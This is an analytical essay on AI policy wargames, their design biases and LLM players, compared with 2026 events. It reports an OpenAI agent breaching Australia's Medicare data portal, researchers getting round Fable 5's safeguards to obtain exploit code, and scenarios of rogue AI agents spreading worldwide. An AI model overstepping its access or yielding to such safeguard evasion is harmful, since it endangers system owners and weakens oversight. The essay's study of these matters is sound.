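A result in one of these exercises can come from a designer's rule, a facilitator's judgment about a move, or a player's choice. Only players' choices are evidence about how people behave, but some of the most quoted results come mostly from designers and facilitators.

### Rules and choices

One way to separate the effects of a game's rules from those of its players' choices is to ask what would happen if every team acted at random. In Intelligence Rising, companies would probably still get ahead of governments, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies advance faster unless governments act early. That result shows what the designers expect of technology companies. The rules also let teams delay deploying their most advanced AI, and a team choosing at random would do so about half the time. No team delayed deployment because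 of imminent safety concerns, so this result is evidence about the players.

| Result | What produced it | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun passive governments (Intelligence Rising) | Rules | The designers' expectations |
| Governments seldom act early (Intelligence Rising) | Choices, with two actions a turn | How people set priorities when attention is scarce |
| American takeovers of companies fall short (Intelligence Rising) | Facilitators' extra checks, and late attempts | Mainly the facilitators' view of American politics |
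| No team delays deployment over safety (Intelligence Rising) | Choices, under rules that reward winning | How people act when a rival may be about to win |
| China has a stolen copy of the leading AI (AI Futures Project) | Script | The designers' forecast |
| Every group wants to attack the AI agents (RAND) | Choices, after a fixed briefing | What informed Americans want once they know the cause |

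Many of the players' choices also depend on what the rules reward. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss, and they consider the players' frequent double-dealing unsurprising in such a game. Players might have deceived each other less if several teams could have won together. The designers could test this by running some games that allow a shared victory and counting the broken promises.

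The finding about deployment is fairly firm for the people who played. If 40 of the 43 games reached the point where a team could wait, and the games were independent, a 7% chance of a delay in each game would produce no delays only about 5% of the time. The true rate for such players under these rules is therefore probably below 7%. It could be very different under other rules, or if players had something real to lose.

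### What the players stood to lose

A player who deploys an unsafe system faces no consequence beyond a bad ending to the game. The earlier calculation about waiting reflected this by giving an unsafe world a value of zero, the same as getting nothing. A real chief executive might consider a catastrophe far worse than losing to a competitor.

Suppose a rival is about to deploy an advanced AI system, and a player must decide whether to deploy one too. Each system is independently safe with probability p. For the player, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth v, and a catastrophe is worth −L. Deploying has an expected value of p² − (1 − p²)L and waiting has an expected value of pv − (1 − p)L, so deploying is better only if p − v is greater than (1 − p)L. If p is 90% and v is 0.5, a player who gives catastrophe a value of zero will deploy, but one who thinks a catastrophe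 is more than four times as bad as winning is good will wait.

Real leaders would not necessarily be more careful. They would also have more to gain, including a fortune or a place in history, and they might persuade themselves that p was 99%. Players, unlike leaders, have no investors or voters to answer to. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, makes the general point that it is a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would under the stress of a real crisis, when cities and millions of lives are at stake.

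The effect of victory conditions on play is easier to study than the effect of stakes. Players raced even before Intelligence Rising had formal victory conditions, but those earlier games also had different rules and less experienced facilitators. A cleaner test would use one version of the game, score some groups on winning and others on how well the world did, and compare how often the two sets of groups waited.

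### What a fixed second turn can show

RAND writes the second turn beforehand, so in Robot Insurgency a group that isolated every suspect data centre and a group that did nothing would both learn, a week later, that AI agents had spread around the world. The exercise therefore can't show which response works, but it can show what players ask, what they think they lack, and where they disagree, which RAND records in its lists.

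A fixed script makes groups easier to compare. If one group recommends confronting China and another recommends talks, the difference probably comes from the players or from chance.

Smith and colleagues could take advantage of this when they give later groups some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted. In Robot Insurgency, some groups might be able to analyse the cyberattack and identify its source quickly. Others might play in a world where the government had already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. RAND also plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios. A capability that players want in both a pandemic and a cyberattack would be a safer investment than one they want in only one scenario.

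To isolate the effect of fast attribution, RAND would need to randomly assign groups to play with or without it and keep everything else the same, including the briefing, the mix of players and the time of year. Comparing new groups with the four original ones wouldn't be enough, because the original groups differed a lot in their mix of officials and analysts, and people's views of AI have changed since those groups played in 2025.

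The comparison would also need more groups. Suppose three out of four ordinary groups advise mobilising against China, and none of four groups with fast attribution does. If fast attribution made no difference, all three would still be ordinary groups about 7% of the time. With 12 groups of each kind, if 12 of the 24 advised mobilising, at least nine of those would be ordinary groups by chance only about 2% of the time. That would take 24 sessions and roughly 300 players. RAND spread its first 52 sessions over nine scenarios, or about six each. It could learn more about cause and effect by repeating one or two scenarios many times.

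Even a clear result would only show how attribution changes the advice. Testing whether that advice leads to a better outcome requires someone to decide how China or the AI agents would respond, so the answer depends on that person's judgement.

### Who plays

RAND looked first for officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then for people from security agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited officials who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or by its own AI specialists. This is a good way to get an informed discussion in two hours, but a real Principals Committee would probably include people who thought the subject was exaggerated and who might spend the first hour disputing the briefing.

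Most players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. An analyst playing the treasury secretary knows the arguments but doesn't have to defend a department or answer to Congress. Analysts may therefore agree too easily to share information or give another agency control. The exercises could underestimate how much time officials in a real crisis would spend disputing who was in charge.

Many players of Intelligence Rising already worried about AI, which should have made them more willing than most people to delay a dangerous system. They never did, and their background makes that finding more convincing. Their background also makes the finding that somebody champions AI safety in almost every game less convincing, because a group that cares about AI safety would be expected to produce a champion.

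Players' professions matter too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people with technical backgrounds focused on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A finding that governments lack ideas could therefore partly depend on how many players had written regulations. Players were also more engaged and inventive in person than online, though the facilitators didn't think this changed the stories that emerged.

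The biggest problem is how players portray China. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western leaders, though they may not have played them more accurately. Even so, after watching players portray a fairly careful China, the facilitators say they have become more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the independence of Western states.

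The games are poor evidence for that change of view. A Western player who worries about AI and plays China faces no elections and has a company that usually cooperates, so the player can do more or less what he or she thinks is right. China's caution in Intelligence Rising may therefore reflect what safety-minded Westerners would do with fewer constraints. Games in which specialists on Chinese politics or former Chinese officials played China would be much better evidence.

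### Who keeps the record

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed the game and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that these overlapping roles pushed the games' stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They would like other teams to build and run AI games so that people can compare the findings.

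Tecott warns that adjudicators often work quickly, without explaining their decisions, and with their own teaching or research goals in mind. They may steer a game toward the outcome they want without acknowledging it. For example, a teacher who wants students to fear nuclear escalation has good reason to let a small conflict grow, and a researcher who later counts how often conflicts grew would be counting the teacher's decisions. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, so this is a serious concern for anything its facilitators decided.

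RAND's script leaves less for an adjudicator to decide, but the results still depend on interpretation. RAND's own analysts chose the key issues, and the reviewers Smith and colleagues thank also worked at RAND. An analyst who expects attribution to matter may notice every remark about it and miss a long argument about money.

Donors could affect the subjects of exercises more than their results. The Long Term Future Fund paid for the early research on Intelligence Rising's games. RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Both have supported a lot of work on extreme risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but organisers who depend on such donors may find it easier to fund an exercise about rogue AI than one about AI progress stalling.

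Organisers could publish anonymised notes, ask two outsiders to classify them separately, and write down before the game what result would surprise them. These steps would take little effort and would not make a game less absorbing for its players. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) say in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that the "guild-like communities" around wargames have often resisted advances in social science.

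### Preparation or prediction

Researchers use games because the alternatives are also weak. Reddie, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "complexity-scarcity gap," in which security crises are too complicated to model from first principles and too rare for good statistics. A sudden jump in AI capability is an extreme case of this gap. Tecott advises avoiding wargames where good real-world data exist and using them where data are scarce.

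Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that the main strength of wargames is ecological validity, or how closely people's behaviour in a test matches their behaviour in the real world. They give four reasons to expect this: games absorb their players, expert players resemble real decision-makers, players interact, and players face the consequences of their own decisions. RAND's AGI exercises have the first three features to some degree, but their players don't face the consequences of their decisions. In Intelligence Rising, players interact and face consequences, but fewer of them resemble real leaders.

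Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think games are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen. Tecott questions this distinction, because understanding the causes of a decision should make similar decisions a little easier to predict. One game can't forecast a crisis, but repeating a well-designed experiment many times could show how a change in conditions tends to affect choices.

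The number of games needed depends on the claim. A single game can show that a move is possible, which was Thomas Schelling's reason for involving other people. If one group in 20 would think of a particular move, four games have about a 19% chance of revealing it, and 43 have about an 89% chance. Showing that the move is common, or that it works, takes many more games. The exercises are therefore much better at finding overlooked problems than at estimating how likely those problems are.

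Designers often reply that their games are meant to prepare people rather than predict events. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, attributes this view to Peter Perla, a leading writer on wargames, who thinks they develop insight by making people face uncertainty and adapt. The journal gives the example of Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said the Pacific War held few surprises because the Naval War College had examined so much of it in games. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady believe that a successful game makes its players decision-makers who cope better with real challenges.

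This is a fair defence of RAND's lists, since a government can prepare a secure communication system without knowing whether rogue AI agents will ever attack. But preparation also depends on claims about the world. A government that spends money on shutdown switches assumes that they would work and that the crisis would resemble the scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are also predicting what a policy would do when they conclude from their games that nationalisation solves the coordination problem most effectively.

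The claim that games improve decisions also needs evidence. Nimitz had decades of other training, so nobody can tell how much wargames improved his decisions. In War on the Rocks, Wong and Heath wrote that little research confirms that wargames improve people's thinking. A reply argued that wargaming is experiential education, which plenty of research supports. That research makes it plausible that players learn something, but it doesn't show that playing an AI exercise helps officials make better decisions in a crisis.

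### How language models play

Human players are expensive, and senior officials are hard to schedule. Language models could play thousands of games, which would be very useful if they made the same choices as people.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats confronted an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether teams heard that the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The researchers also randomly varied whether China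 then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo. This seems to be the same game that *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) records as running from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the military, industry and academia.

In the human games, which had a scripted second turn, China's behaviour affected what teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. If the 48 teams were split evenly, each comparison had 24 teams on each side. That is usually enough to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 70%, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

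Three OpenAI models then played the same game. Each model played 80 games, ten in each of the eight conditions, and simulated a conversation among six team members in every game. The newer, more capable models matched the experts on fewer of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

Some of the differences between human and simulated players would matter a lot in an AI exercise. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when told to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. After a de-escalatory first move, human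 teams chose aggressive actions in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

Those models are now old. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students in four simulations about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Players chose economic, security and political actions from lists of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% of the time in the second. Choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33% of the time.

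The study may make the models look worse than they are. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the published prompt has a model choose for both rounds in one reply. Each role also seems to have had only one student group, and a second group might have disagreed with the first almost as often as the models did. A good score is hard to define without knowing how often people agree with each other.

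The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, but models have played much less peacefully in other set-ups. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played eight countries over a simulated fortnight, and all of them were prone to sudden escalation. Play also varies between models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes an earlier tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. Whether China appears peaceful or ruthless in an exercise could therefore depend on which company's model plays it.

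*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is the test closest to the subject of these exercises. It put models into an AI race with two to five companies, where each company could develop slowly and safely, or go faster and risk losing its final reward. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game or working out expected payoffs. Their strategies were also more extreme than those in published human data. A model that always races because it miscalculated the risk might be mistaken for evidence supporting the Intelligence Rising finding on deployment.

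### Whether AI players can supply the missing repetitions

AI players are attractive because they are fast. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built Snow Globe, a system in which models can play, adjudicate and analyse a game. It finished an exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, whereas a small human group might need 20 minutes or more. They also ran a border crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two peaceful leaders, four times with one peaceful and one warlike leader, and 14 times with two warlike ones.

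Personality clearly mattered here, unlike in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. One likely reason is that Snow Globe's instructions gave leaders a goal, such as protecting the country even if this required starting a war, whereas the other experiment only described team members as "pacifist" or "sociopath". But leaders whose instructions allow war would be expected to fight more often. Another model call then decided the outcome of the leaders' plans, so the 14 conflicts reflect both the players' choices and the adjudicator's. Hogan and Brennen advise against relying heavily on the exact frequencies.

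Running a model many times also adds less information than the same number of independent runs would. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. If the correlation between any two runs is ρ, then n runs are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs are worth about ten independent runs, and further runs can't raise the total above ten. Using several models would help only a little, because companies train them on much of the same text.

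AI players would not solve the problem of Westerners playing China either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a comparison of models with 3,200 people of 16 identities, from a paper titled as a warning that models which replace people can misportray and flatten identity groups. A model that plays a Chinese leader may fluently repeat what English-language writers say about China, and an American player may find it convincing for that reason.

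Researchers can't yet use AI players to estimate how often officials would choose to mobilise, pause or cheat. They would first have to show that the models could predict the choices of human groups whose records the models had not been given. RAND may be able to attempt this, because it has notes from many groups facing the same scenarios. It could adjust the models using the notes from half of the groups and test them on the rest. If the predictions held up, researchers could use the models to help choose which variations were worth trying with people.

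Models are already more useful for testing a game's rules. The designers of Intelligence Rising could have the same models play hundreds of games under the current rules and hundreds more under rules that slow the companies down. If governments kept up only in the slower version, the designers would know how much of the gap between governments and companies comes from their rules. Deterministic players help here, because any difference between the two sets of games is then more likely to come from the rules.

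## Comparing the exercises with what governments did in 2026

Nothing that happened in 2026 was as severe as the cyberattack in Robot Insurgency or the last turn of an Intelligence Rising game. But several events resembled parts of the exercises, and most of the published findings came out beforehand, so the organisers couldn't have fitted those conclusions to the news. Some matches are still weak evidence that the exercises were accurate, because hardly anyone needed a wargame to predict that a government would deal with an AI problem after it appeared. Events that contradicted the games, or that no exercise had included, are more informative.

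### A government that acted fast but late

Governments in Intelligence Rising usually respond to existing products while companies build the next ones. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within about a day of hearing about a problem. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

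The dates below come from Anthropic's post, the president's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register, Axios' hour-by-hour account *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
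| 2 June | President Trump gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, at night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around the safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, about 5:30 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
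| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic restores access the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 broadly |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the framework but doesn't publish it |

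The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The speed doesn't match the games, in which governments were slow. The order also raises a question about the extra rolls that Intelligence Rising's facilitators often require when an American government tries to take over a company. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the export regulations as a strained fit for the order. The Commerce Department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic obeyed the same evening despite the legal doubts. Perhaps facilitators should decide separately whether an order would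 survive in court and whether the company would obey it. They may still be right about takeovers, because nationalising a company is much more drastic than making it withdraw a product.

The timing fits the games better. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government hadn't objected. Officials acted three days after the release because another company called them. Intelligence Rising couldn't have shown how quickly they then moved. Each turn covers two years, so a response within a day would look the same as one that took a year.

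### Skipping the checks

Players in Two Moonshots who wanted to move fast were willing to bypass normal government processes, and the US government seems to have done something similar in June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found no report of an expert-led evaluation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it didn't rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

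Testing other models first might have changed the decision to withdraw Fable. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers. European players faced the same difficulty when an open-weight rival appeared and restricting FlowGPT no longer achieved much.

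Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and fixing it or pausing access. The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

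None of the accounts by Anthropic, Axios or the Center for American Progress mentions an exercise or a playbook behind the decision. The Cato Institute says the White House hadn't previously considered using export controls for this purpose. The framework that the president had ordered ten days earlier might have supplied a procedure, but agencies still had seven weeks to design it. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RAND's players repeatedly identified gaps of this kind. Although this gap shows that a plan was missing, it doesn't show that having one would have led to a better decision.

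### From one withdrawal to a say over releases

The executive order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing. On 1 July, however, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that two leading companies' most powerful models were available only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI had agreed to its restriction before a full release, two weeks after seeing the administration restrict Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

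In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which organisations got early access, a choice the companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules.

This differs from the usual ending of Intelligence Rising, in which an American government fails to take over a company, settles for a partnership, and often leaves the company to decide on deployment. Anthropic did end up in a closer partnership, promising the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. But the government also gained influence over who could use the models and when. One possible reason for the difference is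 that players try to take control at the end of a game, when the companies have become extremely powerful, while in June 2026 the government needed only a letter from the Commerce Department.

It is harder to say whether the government used this influence well. In the Center for American Progress analysis, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but warns that a president could use a secret process to favour friends and punish critics. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The administration had also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a decision was motivated by security or a grudge. Players who meet for an afternoon have no such history, and none of the exercises tests how it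 would affect a president's judgement.

### When the company is the first to know

Players in RAND's exercises wanted more information from AI companies, but a briefing had told them that there was a crisis. The Australian government, by contrast, didn't hear until September that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

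The breach supports the exercises' finding that governments depend on companies, and suggests the exercises understate the problem. In Robot Insurgency, the president's advisers learn within a week that AI agents carried out the attack, whereas the Australians waited about three months. The attack in the exercise kills 26 people, so nobody could overlook it, but a victim can miss a quiet intrusion. RAND could test this by running a version in which the first briefing arrives months after the event and players must work out what else they haven't heard about.

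The right remedy depends on when OpenAI noticed the breach. At a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that voluntary reporting by companies had proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and government response capabilities ready before the next one. A reporting law would shorten the time between a company discovering a breach and telling the government, but reducing any weeks before the company noticed would require better monitoring of the agents.

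The Medicare breach was too small to test what the exercises found about containment. It was a single intrusion with minor effects, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency spread worldwide and seize factories.

### An inspection with the evidence removed

Anthropic gave an outside evaluator much better access than the European cabinets had to FlowGPT. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

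The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, especially for anyone who worries about a race, but a government relying on the published version would have to trust METR's judgement. METR negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

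The remaining uncertainty is large enough to affect a government's plans. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. At those rates, progress that would once have taken Anthropic a year would take between about four and 11 months. Adding other companies' models to the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4 times, at which the same progress would take between eight and nine months.

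These figures also allow a rough check on the speed of AI progress assumed in the AI Futures Project's exercise. By the arithmetic of *AI 2027*, doubling the overall pace of progress requires a multiplier of 3 for algorithmic research, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. If AI is responsible for only 80% of the extra speed, the multiplier is 2.6. METR's full range gives multipliers from 1.2 to 4.8. The comparison is loose because METR measured progress against Anthropic's own earlier pace, when AI was probably already helping, while the story's multiplier compares progress with and without AI help. Still, the designers' assumption about speed looks plausible for late 2026. The figures don't show how quickly progress would accelerate afterwards, which matters more in the game.

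Anthropic's public risk report from August shows how an accurate statement can leave out something important. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

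In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public statement would have had a roughly correct idea of the speed, but might not have realised how close Anthropic was to its threshold. The company in Two Moonshots makes a dramatic claim that could easily be false. A cautious statement that is technically true may be a more realistic problem, and an exercise could give players one to interpret.

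### Six weeks without a training run

No Intelligence Rising team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, so Anthropic was postponing the creation of a system, while the teams in the game already had one and believed releasing it could win them the game.

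Players also accepted restraint while the most powerful systems were some way off, and Anthropic's decision fits that pattern. The delay held the company back fairly little, since smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Delaying one company's largest training run does little to slow its other research and doesn't stop its competitors.

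Intelligence Rising can't represent a six-week delay, because each turn covers two years and a team that wants to wait has to wait for the whole turn. Players might choose restraint more often if they could wait briefly and give up little by doing so. The AI Futures Project's exercise would test this better, since its rounds cover only a few months.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is closer to the choice in the game because it concerns deployment, and it is some evidence against the idea that companies never wait. But Anthropic could still use new models internally, with an experimental 14-day wait before applying each one to capabilities research. The pause was also meant to prevent customers from misusing a model, whereas the final safety roll in the game concerns a system that might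 itself be catastrophic.

The events of June were more like the game. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but the company refused until it received a legal order. It believed the reported problem was minor, and may have been right. Game teams that deploy also usually believe their systems are safe enough. Neither episode shows what a company would do if it had a transformative system, serious doubts about its safety, and a rival about to deploy.

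### Promises made before the crisis

The best endings in Intelligence Rising come from agreements that governments start building years in advance, with strict verification and companies included. In 2026, governments began early and included companies, but they left verification mostly for later.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

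This is close to what Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended after the Ottawa workshop, laying the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later. It is much less than the players in Robot Insurgency wanted, since every group considered cooperation with China vital. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September covers communication during an emergency but doesn't limit either country's AI.

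The finding that somebody usually breaks a treaty can't yet be tested against the Paris Call, because the Call doesn't ban any research that a signatory could secretly continue. A company that skipped outside testing could also say that testing wasn't appropriate. Vague terms make an agreement easier to sign and comply with, but they give signatories little reason to trust each other more than before.

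The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, should be easier to judge. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by then. The quality of the audits will take longer to judge, partly because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
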